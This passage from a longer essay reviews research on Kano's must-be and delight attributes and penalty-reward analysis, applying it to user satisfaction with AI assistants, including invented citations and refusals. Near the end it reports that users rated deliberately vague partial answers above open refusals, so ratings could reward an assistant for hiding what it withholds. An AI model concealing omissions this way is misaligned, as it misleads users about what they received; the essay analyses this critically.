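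Reviews of the literature suggest that few researchers have tried to resolve these conflicts. Löfgren and Witell reviewed 33 papers in 2008 and wrote, as Chapman and Callegaro quote them, that many of the new methods "lack the scientific basis that would justify inclusion in the theory". Witell, Löfgren and Dahlgaard covered 147 papers in *Theory of attractive quality and the Kano methodology* (2013) and complained that too many applied the method without asking what the results meant for the theory. But Witell and Löfgren also wrote, in a 2007 article, that the theory has a solid foundation. Chapman and Callegaro point out that the 1984 paper itself never claimed that its questions or scoring were correct or would apply generally.

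### Scores instead of categories

Some of these problems come from forcing each feature into one category. In *Requirements classification in Kano Model*, Madzík, Shahin and colleagues (2024) propose instead giving each pair of answers two scores, one for potential to satisfy and one for potential to dissatisfy. They tested this on restaurant services and report that it was simpler and more accurate. A feature such as the camera then gets a moderate score on both, rather than being classified as a delight based on 31% of respondents.

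Madzík and colleagues derive the scores from Kano's curves, whose shapes are largely assumed. The scores also still depend on the same five answers, so they can't correct for people who say "like" when they mean "expect".

Yoon and Lee tested an older scoring method by William DuMouchel, which also replaces the evaluation table with numbers. It agreed with their two groups on only 39% and 48% of the services. But they had to convert the scores back into categories to make the comparison, which loses the main advantage of scores. When they classified the services using Better and Worse, which keep the evaluation table, agreement was much higher, at 78% and 91%.

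Having two scores is also useful only if they differ. In a survey about e-health software, Mkpojiogu and Hashim (2016), in *Understanding the relationship between Kano model's customer satisfaction scores and self-stated requirements*, found that each score had a correlation of 0.96 with the average of the two. The features in that survey apparently differed mostly in how much people cared about them overall. In Kong and colleagues' survey of Chinese academics, by contrast, the services with the highest Worse scores had the lowest Better scores.

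### Consequences for the surveys of AI tools

These problems affect small surveys most. Chen and Ma had 158 respondents, and the leading categories for many of their items were only a few points apart. If their shares exactly matched those of the whole population, a new sample of the same size would label large text a must-be attribute again only about two times in three, and companionable chat a delight little more than half the time. Voice interaction and the prominent icon, whose leading categories are well ahead, would almost always keep their labels. Young and colleagues had 200 respondents, which meets the minimum only for features that divide respondents no more than the camera does.

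Kong and colleagues had 412 respondents, and their delight and performance categories are far apart. The Worse scores of the delights go no lower than −0.22, while those of the performance services are all −0.53 or lower. Sampling error in these scores is about 0.05 at most, so it can't explain the gap.

The academics in that survey also seem to have rarely confused "like" with "must be". If many had hesitated between the two answers, some would have said they liked having data privacy, and its Better score would be well above 0.08. Even the touch screen got 0.26. Perhaps the academics answered more carefully than people in a quick online poll, or the Chinese wording separated the two answers more clearly. The published data don't include individual answers, so outsiders can't check.

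The labels of the seven performance services remain the most doubtful. Their coefficients don't show how many academics would both like having a service and dislike lacking it, but the phone data allow a guess. If the two answers were as unrelated as they were for phones, literature gap identification would be a performance attribute for 42% of academics, a delight for 23%, a must-be attribute for 22%, and a matter of indifference for 13%. Performance would still be the most common category for all seven services, at 34% to 42% of respondents.

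Reliability may also depend on where a survey takes place. Latta's *Reverse and Questionable Responses Using the Kano Method in International Surveys* found large differences between countries. According to Quirk's, reverse and questionable answers ranged from 11% in one Far Eastern country to 53% in another, and were less common in North America than in the other regions. Most of the AI surveys come from China and South Korea, so it is worth checking their share of such answers before trusting the categories.

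Chapman and Callegaro recommend dropping the standard answers and asking about appeal and concern on separate scales. For the literature summary, people could rate how much it appeals to them that every cited paper exists, and separately how much an invented paper would concern them. A scale from "not at all" to "extremely" would also record how strongly people feel, which the Kano questionnaire does not.

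## Estimating asymmetry from satisfaction ratings

Market researchers can also look for must-be and delight attributes without asking customers to imagine a product or service that lacks them. They ask customers to rate one they have used, both overall and on each attribute, then use regression to estimate how poor and good performance on each attribute relate to overall satisfaction. Brandt devised this method, penalty-reward analysis, in the late 1980s.

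### Separate coefficients for poor and good performance

Suppose several hundred students rate the literature summaries that an assistant wrote for them. Each student scores the citations, the insight and the summary as a whole from 1 to 5. The analyst replaces each attribute rating with two dummy variables, which can only be 0 or 1. "Low" is 1 for a rating of 1 or 2, "High" is 1 for a rating of 4 or 5, and both are 0 for a middling 3. The regression equation is then:

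satisfaction = b + p₁ · Low(citations) + r₁ · High(citations) + p₂ · Low(insight) + r₂ · High(insight) + error

Here b is the expected satisfaction of a student who finds both attributes middling. The penalty p is the change in satisfaction that goes with a low rating, and the reward r is the change that goes with a high one. Each additional attribute adds two terms. An ordinary regression has only one slope per attribute, so it assumes that going from poor to middling matters as much as going from middling to good.

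Suppose b is 3.2 and the analysis gives these invented results:

| Attribute | Penalty | Reward | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | −1.4 | 0.2 | Must-be |
| Coverage | −0.8 | 0.8 | Performance |
| Insight | −0.1 | 0.9 | Delight |

A student who finds the citations poor, the coverage middling and the insight good should have a satisfaction of 3.2 − 1.4 + 0.9, or 2.7. The equation adds the same 0.9 for insight whether or not the citations are good, so in this basic form it assumes no veto rule.

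The analysis uses Kano's category names, but their meaning has shifted because the baseline is a middling rating rather than the neutral point. For the student described earlier, satisfaction with the citations rises in a straight line from −2 to 0, passing −1 halfway. The penalty and the reward are therefore both 1, and the analysis would call real citations a performance attribute, even though full delivery leaves this student only neutral.

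Penalty-reward analysis can't test the mildest claim about asymmetry, which is about the neutral point, because the bend it looks for in the middle of the curve could come from either curvature or loss aversion. The Kano questionnaire covers only the end points, so the two methods could give different results for the same attribute and both be correct.

### Patients, car owners and supermarket shoppers

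The best-known evidence for asymmetry comes from *The Asymmetric Impact of Negative and Positive Attribute-Level Performance on Overall Satisfaction* (Mittal, Ross and Baldasare, 1998), which analyzed ratings from 4,517 health-care patients and two groups of car owners (9,359 and 13,759 people). Poor performance on an attribute affected overall satisfaction more than good performance did, as loss aversion would predict. The same was true of intention to buy again. Chance is an unlikely explanation with samples this large.

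The evidence on curvature was weaker. *Understanding the nature of the value-satisfaction-loyalty chain concerning asymmetry and nonlinearity* (Van Camp, 2015) reports that when Mittal and colleagues pooled all attributes, the returns to better performance diminished on the positive side but not on the negative side. When they tested attributes one at a time, the returns diminished on both sides, but a straight line fitted the data equally well.

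Streukens and de Ruyter (2004), in *Reconsidering Nonlinearity and Asymmetry in Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Models*, found that asymmetric and nonlinear equations explained satisfaction no better than straight lines among customers of dry cleaners, fast-food restaurants and supermarkets. They suggest that the stakes were too low for loss aversion and the services too familiar for pleasant surprises. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. If it is right, asymmetry in ratings of AI assistants could depend on the task, because a dinner recipe has lower stakes than a dissertation.

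How well an equation fits is also a weak test of asymmetry. Suppose attribute ratings follow a bell curve, and satisfaction falls twice as fast below the average rating as it rises above it. A straight line would still explain 96% as much of the variation in satisfaction as the correct, bent line. If the bent line explained 50%, the straight line would explain 48%, a gap that could easily be missed in a modest survey. But Van Camp reports that Streukens and de Ruyter also looked for asymmetry directly and found none.

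Later results are mixed. *Preventing or fixing a problem* finds an asymmetry and advises managers to concentrate on deficiencies. Van Camp describes data on car servicing in Slovenia in which the asymmetry ran the other way, with good performance mattering more than poor performance on every attribute. Rice Business, a publication of Rice University's business school, reports both patterns among oil and gas customers. Poor communication hurt more than good communication helped, but exceeding expectations on sustainability helped more than falling short hurt.

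Nobody appears to have pooled penalties and rewards across studies in a meta-analysis. Doing so would be hard because the coefficients depend on the rating scale and on what each team counted as low or high.

### New and experienced users of online services

Some of the differences may come from how long people have used a service. Bauer, Falk and colleagues (2008), in *New Insights in the Quality-Satisfaction Link*, surveyed 456 customers of online shops and 558 users of a German internet portal's price-comparison service. They counted the lowest quarter of scores on each attribute as low and the highest quarter as high, then compared newer users with long-term ones. Each cell below gives the penalty, then the reward, as standardized coefficients:

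| Attribute | Shop, newer | Shop, long-term | Portal, newer | Portal, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System availability | −0.14, 0.12 | −0.14, 0.04 | −0.32, 0.32 | −0.30, 0.10 |
| Privacy | −0.10, 0.15 | −0.34, 0.19 | −0.33, 0.35 | −0.44, 0.24 |
| Enjoyment | −0.20, 0.17 | −0.14, 0.27 | −0.41, 0.42 | −0.40, 0.45 |
| Image (status from using the site) | −0.18, 0.22 | −0.16, 0.27 | −0.29, 0.32 | −0.36, 0.46 |

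For long-term users, availability and privacy look like must-be attributes on both sites. The penalty for poor availability was about the same in both groups, but the reward for good availability was much smaller among long-term users, who apparently no longer gave a site credit for working.

Bauer and colleagues tested seven attributes in four groups of users and counted 17 of the 28 effects as asymmetric. They accepted t-values as low as 1.30, which is generous, and only 10 of the effects meet the usual threshold of about 1.97. The reward was larger than the penalty in six of those 10, and the other four were larger penalties for availability and privacy among long-term users of each of the two sites. These data support the idea that attributes differ, but they count against the idea that poor performance generally matters more.

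The comparison between newer and long-term users is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two groups were different people. Someone who suffered a serious privacy failure in the first month may have left before becoming a long-term user. Only a survey that followed the same people could show that their reactions changed.

### How ratings can create or hide asymmetry

Satisfied customers already rate near the top of the scale, which can make a symmetric effect look asymmetric. Suppose that people who find an attribute middling have an overall satisfaction of 4.5 on a 5-point scale. Poor performance lowers satisfaction by 1.5, and good performance raises it by 1.5. People answer 3 after poor performance, but after good performance they can only answer 5, not 6. The regression then gives a penalty of 1.5 and a reward of 0.5, so a performance attribute looks almost like a must-be.

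The cap on ratings could explain part of what Mittal and colleagues found if their patients and car owners were mostly content. It would also distort strong attributes more than weak ones. An attribute with a true effect of 0.4 in each direction would fit under the cap and look symmetric, so two performance attributes could end up in different categories just because one matters more. But a cap can't make a reward larger than a penalty, so it doesn't explain the results for enjoyment and image.

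The cap may also be partly real, since people may reach a point where they can't be any happier with a search engine or a car. A longer scale would help distinguish the two cases. The shape of the curve also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Van Camp describes a study of car owners by Mittal and Kamakura (2001) in which the intention to buy the same brand again rose less and less as satisfaction increased, while actual repeat purchases rose more and more.

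The penalty is also hard to estimate when most customers are satisfied, because few give low ratings. In the Slovenian car data, more than 56% of the answers were "satisfied" or better and only about 6% were on the low side. In a survey of 500 people with those shares, about 30 would give the low ratings needed to estimate the penalty, and about 280 would give the high ratings needed to estimate the reward. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.20 for the penalty and 0.09 for the reward. Even a penalty of 0.8 and a reward of 0.4 would not differ significantly. Low ratings are even scarcer when customers leave without complaining, as dissatisfied chatbot users in South Korea tended to do.

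The cut-offs can produce asymmetry even when the relationship is linear. Suppose satisfaction rises by half a point for each point on a 9-point attribute scale, with 5 as the middle. If the few low raters average 4 and the many high raters average 8, the penalty is 0.5 and the reward is 1.5, which looks like a delight attribute. Using the lowest and highest quarters of the ratings, as Bauer and colleagues did, tends to cause the opposite error when most ratings are high, because the top quarter is then close to the middle ratings while the bottom quarter extends far below them.

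An analyst can also use the wrong test for asymmetry. A penalty and a reward are symmetric if they sum to zero, as −1 and 1 do. Van Camp surveyed 166 people, nearly all aged between 18 and 30, about the furniture chain IKEA, but tested whether the penalty and reward were equal as signed numbers. That test would classify even −1 and 1 as asymmetric, and it found asymmetry in all six aspects of value that the survey covered. For efficiency, the penalty was −0.93 and the reward was 2.15, which sum to 1.22. The published t-values imply a standard error of at least 1.04 for that sum, so the asymmetry could easily be due to chance.

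Attributes that rise and fall together are harder to deal with. On the German portal, privacy and image had a correlation of 0.83. Protecting people's data seems unlikely to make a price-comparison site a status symbol, so the correlation is more likely due to a halo effect, in which people who like a site rate everything about it highly. Bauer and colleagues estimated each attribute's effect separately, so the effect they attributed to privacy may be due to something else.

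A halo effect can also change an attribute's category. Suppose a student finds an invented paper in a summary, gets angry and rates the summary's insight low as well as its citations. Low insight then appears to cause dissatisfaction that the citations caused. Putting both attributes in one equation helps only if enough students give the two different ratings.

Several researchers have proposed other regressions for these reasons. In *Empirical research on Kano's model and customer satisfaction*, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2017) review criticisms of dummy variables, including that they handle skewed ratings poorly, and list alternatives such as ridge regression, which handles correlated attributes better. They prefer logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a customer is satisfied overall. In their study of cyclists, they also widened the satisfaction scale to 100 points. These changes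 address the skew and the cap, but no regression can fully remove a halo effect from the ratings.

### Controlling the combinations

Researchers can avoid correlated attributes by choosing which combinations people judge. In *How do the interactions of service attributes affect customer satisfaction?*, Tontini, Solberg Søilen and Silveira described pizzerias to 119 Brazilian business students. The pizzerias varied in whether they were clean, had courteous waiters, offered pasta, and filled the crust with topping. That makes 16 combinations, and because each value of one attribute appears equally often with each value of every other, no two attributes are correlated.

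A Kano questionnaire had classified cleanliness as a must-be attribute, courtesy as a performance attribute and the two extras as delights. These were the average satisfaction scores for four of the combinations, with negative numbers for dissatisfaction:

| | Without courtesy, pasta and filled crust | With all three |
|---|---|---|
| Not clean | −4.40 | −2.78 |
| Clean | −1.13 | 4.46 |

Courtesy and the two extras together added 1.62 points in a dirty pizzeria and 5.59 in a clean one. If the effects were additive, the clean pizzeria with courtesy and both extras would have scored about 0.5. The standard penalty-reward equation would not capture this difference because it has no term for combinations.

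Tontini and colleagues found that courtesy and the extras raised satisfaction in a dirty pizzeria, but not by enough to make it positive. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that nothing can compensate for a must-be failure. Students scored a clean pizzeria with nothing else above a dirty one with everything else. A veto rule would require that order, but a heavy weight on cleanliness would also produce it. The other attributes also changed the effect of cleanliness, which added 7.24 points when they were all good and only 3.27 when none were. The study included a single must-be attribute, and students rated imagined restaurants.

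Messinger, Ward and Finn report a related pattern in how customers judge services. Strengths and weaknesses offset each other when the overall impression is negative, but the rule becomes partly conjunctive when it is positive, so good overall satisfaction requires several attributes to be good at once. This pattern falls between ordinary trade-offs and a veto. For the literature summary, it would mean that insight can make a bad summary less bad but can't make it good while the citations are invented.

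### Different methods, different categories

*The factor structure of customer satisfaction* (Matzler and Sauerwein, 2002) applied penalty-reward analysis and the importance grid to ratings of a hospital's IT department and found that the two methods gave different results. The importance grid compares how important people say an attribute is with how strongly it predicts their satisfaction. An attribute that people call important but that predicts little counts as a must-be. If must-be and delight were stable properties of attributes, both methods should have classified the attributes in the same way.

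One reason may be that the grid uses a single number for prediction. If the hospital's network almost never fails, its reliability hardly varies and can't predict who is satisfied. The grid would then classify reliability as a must-be attribute even if an outage would lower satisfaction as much as an unusually fast connection would raise it.

Bartikowski and Llosa (2004), in *Customer satisfaction measurement*, applied four classification methods in one study and warned that an unsuitable method can lead to useless or costly decisions. Methods that agree could still share a bias, so some researchers have looked for an outside standard. Ray, Gotteland and Casacci, in *How to Measure the Asymmetric Relationship Between Attribute-Level Performance and Overall Satisfaction?*, asked experts to classify eight attributes through the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements over several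 rounds. The researchers then ranked five classification methods by how well each reproduced the experts' categories from the answers of 1,489 respondents.

This ranking is less certain than the large number of respondents suggests. The comparison has only eight cases, one for each attribute, so a method that gets six right is barely distinguishable from one that gets five. Experts may also be wrong about what satisfies customers.

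Mikulić and Prebežac (2011), in *A critical review of techniques for classifying quality attributes*, argue that some of these comparisons rest on a confusion. Kano's horizontal axis shows what the product delivers, while penalty-reward analysis uses how well customers think it performs. They consider the analysis useful for measuring an attribute's effect on satisfaction but doubt it can assign Kano's categories. A delight attribute in Kano's sense can do more harm than good in the ratings. For example, drivers don't mind if a car lacks a self-retracting antenna, but a driver whose antenna jams halfway will rate it badly and may be quite annoyed.

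The claim that holds up best across these methods is that attributes differ in whether poor or good performance matters more. It doesn't depend on one form of question, and the two long-term user groups in Bauer and colleagues' study agree on which attributes belong at the must-be end. The category of any particular attribute is much less certain. A general rule that poor performance matters more than good fares worst, because the Slovenian data and most of the clear asymmetries among the online users contradict it. Satisfaction ratings give almost no support for a strict veto, although the pizzeria data suggest that a basic failure can make other strengths worth much less.

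### The missing study of AI assistants

No one seems to have published a penalty-reward analysis of AI assistants. Young and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users, but they used the Kano questionnaire instead.

*Cross-industry insights into AI chatbot experience* (Shao, Kim and Zhao) fits an ordinary regression to survey responses from 789 American users of chatbots in retail, financial services and information companies. Convenience was the strongest predictor of satisfaction overall, and getting useful information predicted satisfaction only in financial services. Because the regression has one coefficient per attribute, it can't show whether convenient chatbots please people, inconvenient ones annoy them, or both. It also can't show why useful information didn't predict satisfaction in retail. Retail customers may not care about it, or nearly all of them may have got the information they needed,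 in which case it could be a must-be attribute that seldom failed.

Researchers could easily reanalyze data of this kind with separate terms for low and high ratings. For the literature summary, though, students' perception of the citations could differ from their actual quality, which would be a serious problem. A student who never looks up an invented paper will rate the citations highly and may be delighted with the summary. The analysis would count that student as evidence that good citations are rewarded. To estimate the penalty for invented papers, researchers would have to control which summaries contain them, as Tontini and colleagues controlled the pizzerias, and make sure that students learn the papers are invented.

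## Incidents, reviews and ratings from users of assistants

People also reveal what they think of a product when they recall good and bad experiences with it, write reviews, or rate an answer an assistant has just given them. This evidence comes from actual use, whereas a Kano questionnaire asks people to imagine it. But much of the evidence covers only failures. To identify a must-be attribute, researchers need to know that failure greatly lowers satisfaction and that excellence on the same attribute adds little.

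### Good and bad experiences with smartphones

Herzberg's method of collecting memorable events works for products as well as jobs. In *Does Herzberg's Notion of Hygienes and Motivators Apply to User Experience?* (2015), Tuch and Hornbæk used it to analyze 303 events in which people felt good or bad about their smartphone. They identified technical quality and price as hygiene factors, and utility and convenience as motivators. In Kano's terms, technical quality is a must-be attribute and convenience is a delighter.

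Researchers on user experience had expected a different division. Tuch, van Schaik and Hornbæk (2016) explain in *Leisure and Work, Good and Bad* that one interpretation of Herzberg treats a product's practical qualities as hygiene factors, because they only remove obstacles, and treats novelty and self-expression as motivators. On this view, usability is a must-be attribute and beauty is a delight. But utility and convenience, which are practical qualities, pleased the smartphone owners.

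A later survey of smartphone and smartwatch users by Van Der Linden, Hellemans and colleagues (2024) comes closer to the older view. Practical qualities tended to elicit negative emotions, and the other qualities mostly elicited positive ones. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because "practical" can cover both technical quality, which Tuch and Hornbæk classified as a hygiene factor, and utility, which they did not. An AI assistant's helpfulness should probably be divided the same way, since a student may be delighted with a summary that saves a week of reading and annoyed by one that breaks off halfway.

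These reports are relevant to the mildest of the four claims about asymmetry, which concerns only the neutral point. They show what people mention when pleased or displeased, but counting mentions doesn't measure how strongly anyone felt, so it can't establish curvature or loss aversion. It also doesn't show whether a useful phone makes up for a faulty one, which is what matters for a veto rule.

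### Credit for successes and blame for failures

Herzberg's method has a known bias. *Motivation-Hygiene Theory* acknowledges that support for the theory comes almost entirely from reports of memorable events, and that defense mechanisms can influence these reports. People like to credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures. An engineer may therefore credit a good month to his own achievement and blame a bad month on his supervisor. Achievement then looks like a motivator and supervision like a hygiene factor, even if both affected him in good and bad months.

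The smartphone results could have the same origin. Someone who uses her phone to get through an unfamiliar city remembers finding her way, which a researcher would probably classify as utility. If the phone freezes, she remembers the fault, which counts as technical quality. Both experiences depend on whether the phone works, but they are classified differently. This could happen even more easily with assistants, because the user writes the prompt. A student can credit a good summary to her own clever question and blame the assistant for an invented paper.

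People may blame technology even for the effects of a power cut. In one account that Tuch and colleagues collected, a person lost most of an essay when the power went out, rewrote it, lost it again in the same storm, and remarked that this never happens with pen and paper. In the study, 199 people described a good experience with technology and 145 others described a bad one. They also rated how far the technology had caused the experience and how usable it was. After bad experiences, people who blamed the technology more rated it as less usable (standardized coefficient −0.17). After good experiences, giving the technology credit was only weakly related to its usability rating (0.06). This is consistent with blame affecting ratings more than credit does, but with samples of this size, the difference in size between the two coefficients could easily be due to chance.

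Asking people to rate every possible cause should reduce the bias, because they can't leave out the unflattering ones. Tuch and colleagues describe research from 2001 in which Sheldon and colleagues asked people how far a satisfying or unsatisfying event in their lives had met each of ten psychological needs. Autonomy, competence, relatedness and self-esteem mattered most in both kinds of event. A lack of security was one of the main reasons for unsatisfying events, but having it mattered much less in satisfying ones. So even with this better method, at least one need resembled a must-be attribute, though the most important needs resembled performance attributes.

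### Reviews of ChatGPT

People often write reviews soon after using a product, which avoids some of the problems of memory, and the reviews' dates let researchers track changes. Nyamsuren and Geum used reviews of ChatGPT as the case study for their revision of Kano's model. Their method groups the reviews by topic, measures how positive or negative they are, and looks for times when the pattern changes. It replaces Kano's categories with eight types of attribute, including "star performer", "fan favorite" and "silent necessity".

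Names like "silent necessity" point to a difficulty with reviews. Few reviews mention that ChatGPT opened and replied. When reviewers rarely mention an attribute, they may take it for granted or not care about it, and a count of mentions can't distinguish the two. An outage would, because people would complain only if they cared. Reviews therefore provide the best evidence about must-be attributes when something breaks. Like reports of good and bad events, reviews are mainly evidence about the neutral point.

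Changes in reviews over time are harder to interpret for ChatGPT than for a table clock. Suppose praise for its summaries fades and complaints about invented papers become more common. Users may have come to expect real citations, a new version of the model may invent more papers, or academics who check references may have joined users who never did. Only the first explanation involves a change in what people expect. To isolate it, researchers would have to show the same people the same answers at different times.

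### From delight to must-be

In 2001 Kano proposed that a new feature begins as a delight, becomes a performance attribute as people get used to it, and ends up as a must-be attribute. Some versions of the theory add a period of indifference at the beginning or the end. The idea matters for AI assistants because their features change quickly. If it is right, a reward model trained on last year's judgements could score responses too highly for things that users now take for granted.

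In *Kano's Method in Product Design*, Borgianni (2016) tested the theory using published Kano surveys. He found 176 pairs of results in which different surveys had covered the same feature in different years. Most came from universities, hotels, banks and packaging, with six pairs each from mobile phones and notebook computers and four from websites. For each starting category, he estimated how the chance of ending in each of the four main categories changed with the number of years between the surveys.

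The results partly match the theory. Features that began as delights became more likely to be performance attributes at first, and must-be attributes later. Performance attributes tended to become must-be attributes, on average after five to seven years. But the chance that a delight would remain a delight, or become one again, also grew with time, which the theory does not predict. Must-be attributes fairly often became performance attributes but rarely became delights. Features that began as indifferent showed no clear pattern of change.

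Some of this movement probably has nothing to do with time. The two surveys in a pair had different respondents and often different wording, and the Kano questionnaire can give a feature a new label even when nobody's opinion has changed. Respondents who waver between "it must be that way" and "I like it" would be enough to move some features from must-be to performance. Such random errors don't easily explain why delights often became must-be attributes while the reverse was rare, so that difference is stronger evidence of change over time.

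The curves over time deserve less confidence because Borgianni estimated 36 coefficients from 176 pairs. He fitted four models, one for each starting category, and each has nine coefficients because it has four outcomes and both time and its square affect the odds. The proper test would be to give the Kano questionnaire to the same consumers twice, years apart, but he knew of no study that had done this. Bauer and colleagues' comparison of newer and long-term users of online services also fits the theory, but it too compared different people.

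A survey that followed the same people could also show whether drift involves loss aversion. Suppose a new user feels nothing when a summary lacks links to its sources and gains one unit of satisfaction when it has them. If only the neutral point moves as the user gets used to links, having them is later worth 0 and lacking them −1, so the difference is still one unit. With a loss aversion coefficient of 2, lacking them is worth −2 and the difference doubles. Kano categories can't distinguish these cases, because the links change from a delight to a must-be attribute in both.

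### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

Ratings of actual answers are closer to what reward models learn from. In each conversation in the PRISM dataset, up to four language models answered the same opening prompt, and the person who wrote it scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues used 7,978 of these conversations in their study of stated priorities. They compared each answer only with the others in its conversation, so a generous rater or an easy prompt could not distort the results. They also allowed for differences in the models' general quality.

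An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points more. Each standard deviation of refusal or disclaimer language, such as a reminder that the writer is an AI, was associated with 2.14 fewer points. The units make these figures hard to compare, so they don't show whether people care more about length or refusals. Refusal phrases are probably rare, so an answer that contains one may be several standard deviations from a typical answer. If one answer in 20 had such a phrase, for example, a single phrase would amount to about 4.6 standard deviations and lower the score by about 10 points. The regression also holds length constant, so a short refusal would lose further points for its length.

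Neither figure shows an asymmetry. Each feature has only one slope, so the regression assumes that an unusually short answer loses as much as an unusually long one gains. For refusals, the good end of the scale is an answer with none, which most people would expect from most prompts. The measure of coherence has the same limitation. It counts defects, such as text that breaks off or repeats itself, so an answer with no defects gets the best possible score whether its prose is dull or brilliant. Each standard deviation of coherence was associated with 1.58 more points, but the data include no corresponding measure of excellent writing.

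Using software to analyze participants' written comments, Chen and colleagues found that 32% of participants praised an answer for its detail at least once, and 24% asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer. The software missed many indirect requests, so the share who wanted more detail is probably higher than 24%. These comments suggest that detail is a performance attribute, at least for the short answers in PRISM, which had a median length of 57 words. People would seldom praise detail if it were a must-be attribute, and would seldom complain about its absence if it were a delight. Only 3% of participants complained about refusals or evasion.

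Ratings and choices can also lead to different conclusions about the same answers. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analyzed PRISM ratings from 1,394 people, using software to estimate the probability that each answer was toxic (rude or disrespectful). When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that an answer received the top score in its conversation were about 11% higher, but its score was about 5% lower.

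A toxic answer can win more often than any of its rivals and still have a low average score if it divides people. Suppose three people in ten score a rude answer 90 and the rest score it 10, while everybody scores the other three answers about 60. The rude answer comes first 30% of the time, more often than any other, but its average score is only 34. A record of which answer won would not show how much the other seven people disliked it.

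The real disagreement may be smaller than it looks from the percentages. The effect on top scores was clear only in conversations about controversial topics. Kyrychenko and colleagues also took the logarithm of the scores, so a fall from 10 to 1 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 10. This gives very low scores extra weight and builds a kind of curvature into the analysis, so the result isn't evidence that people's own satisfaction is curved.

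Even a rating may not capture what a user thinks. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people about their chats with language models, and software scored the sentiment of their replies. These scores correlated only weakly with the ratings the same people gave. The software may have misread some replies, but people may also rate a chat highly despite having many complaints about it.

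### An experiment on refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, controlled which answers people saw, so their results are better evidence of cause and effect. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each eight requests to make, for 3,840 ratings in total. Each request came with a harmless or harmful purpose. For example, participants might ask how to make a fire without matches because they were going camping, or because they wanted to destroy evidence of a crime.

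The chatbot fully answered four of each person's requests and held back on the other four, in four different ways. It could simply refuse, refuse and explain why, redirect the person to a safer topic, or partially comply by giving a deliberately vague answer without admitting that anything was missing. Participants then rated their satisfaction and the chatbot's compliance on seven-point scales. The table gives the change in each rating compared with a full answer. The last two columns are sums of coefficients from a second regression, which included the purpose of the request.

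| Response | Perceived compliance | Satisfaction, all requests | Satisfaction, harmless purpose | Satisfaction, harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.34 | −1.41 | −1.56 | −1.25 |
| Refusal with explanation | −3.39 | −2.68 | −3.16 | −2.21 |
| Redirection | −3.13 | −2.74 | −3.01 | −2.47 |
| Direct refusal | −4.18 | −3.45 | −3.94 | −2.95 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by well over twice as much as partial compliance did, and it raised frustration by 2.85 points, compared with 1.11. People with a harmless purpose minded every form of refusal more than people with a harmful one. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, but they interpret coefficients that their design can't separate. The chatbot's behavior counted as appropriate only when it refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one, so purpose and response together determined appropriateness.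 Only sums of these coefficients have a clear meaning, and the sums give the pattern in the table. These results assume that participants, who were playing a part, reacted as real campers or criminals would.

The large penalties don't establish that a full answer is a must-be attribute, because participants in the experiment saw nothing better than a full answer. Full answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 for satisfaction, so even an extraordinary answer could have added at most 1.48 points, less than half of what a direct refusal took away. The scale would therefore have made failure look more important than excellence even if their true effects were equal.

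The score of 5.52 is also slight evidence against the must-be label. People who take an answer for granted should feel neutral when they get one, but these participants seem to have been fairly pleased. However, the scale ran from "not at all satisfied" to "extremely satisfied", so it had no clear neutral point, and some people may have chosen 5 or 6 to mean that nothing was wrong.

The experiment offers a rough test of curvature if perceived compliance is treated as the degree of delivery. Satisfaction rose by 0.72 points per point of compliance between a direct refusal and partial compliance, and by 1.05 between partial compliance and a full answer. Kano's must-be curve has the opposite shape, steepest at the bottom. The observed pattern is more like that of an academic whose satisfaction drops most at the first invented paper. But direct refusals already averaged about 2 on a scale that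 starts at 1, and this lack of room to fall further could alone have flattened the lower part of the curve.

Ratings like these could also reward an assistant for hiding what it leaves out. Participants were more satisfied with partial compliance, which was deliberately vague, than with an open refusal. They noticed some of the vagueness, since they rated partial compliance 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer. They might have been less satisfied if they had known that the chatbot was withholding information on purpose. The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested ranked these responses differently than users did.

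### Relevance over a whole conversation

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, studied how conversations develop by analyzing 2,118 conversations between crowdworkers and an assistant. The crowdworkers rated each conversation on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". Software converted each turn into a list of numbers, so that turns with similar meanings lay close together. The researchers used the distance between a question and its answer to measure how irrelevant the answer was.

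The effect of relevance on users' satisfaction depended on the task. Gooding and Grefenstette report that in support chats about accessibility, satisfaction fell sharply when the assistant's answers became less relevant over time. In casual chats, they suggest, a single highly relevant reply could raise satisfaction a great deal, even if much of the conversation wandered. Relevance would then be close to a must-be attribute in the support chats and a delight in the casual ones.

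The evidence for this contrast is thin. For the changes in relevance in accessibility chats and for the best reply in casual chats, the tables give p-values but no effect sizes. A small p-value shows that satisfaction varied with relevance, but not how much it varied or whether losing relevance lowered it more than gaining relevance raised it. The penalty for repetition is clearer. Satisfaction was 0.70 points lower in accessibility chats, 0.64 in troubleshooting and 0.38 in educational chats for each increase of 0.1 in the similarity of an assistant's two most similar replies, on a scale where 1 means identical. But these estimates assume a straight-line relationship, so they can't show an asymmetry either.

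Across all tasks, Gooding and Grefenstette found that users tolerated a first answer that was slightly off the point, but their satisfaction fell once the answer was too far off. This satisfaction curve resembles Kano's must-be curve and is the opposite of the pattern in the refusal experiment. Both findings could be right, since one study observed relevance and the other controlled refusals, and satisfaction may curve differently for different attributes of an assistant.

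Users also seem to have forgiven early mistakes. Satisfaction was highest when a stable conversation followed a poor first answer, and lowest when an erratic one followed a good first answer. The lowest satisfaction fits the idea from prospect theory that people judge outcomes against a reference level, since a good start raises expectations. The highest satisfaction counts against a veto rule, at least for irrelevant first answers, because later strengths made up for the failure.

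These patterns need confirmation before anyone relies on them. Gooding and Grefenstette put the largest combined effect of two measures at 12.03, although two ratings on a five-point scale can't differ by more than 4. The fitted surface probably extends to combinations that few conversations contained. They also write that satisfaction is consistently higher when a user's prompts stay close to the earlier conversation, which they call semantic cohesion, but its coefficient in their table is −3.04. They only observed the conversations, so some of the erratic turns may have come from users who were already annoyed.

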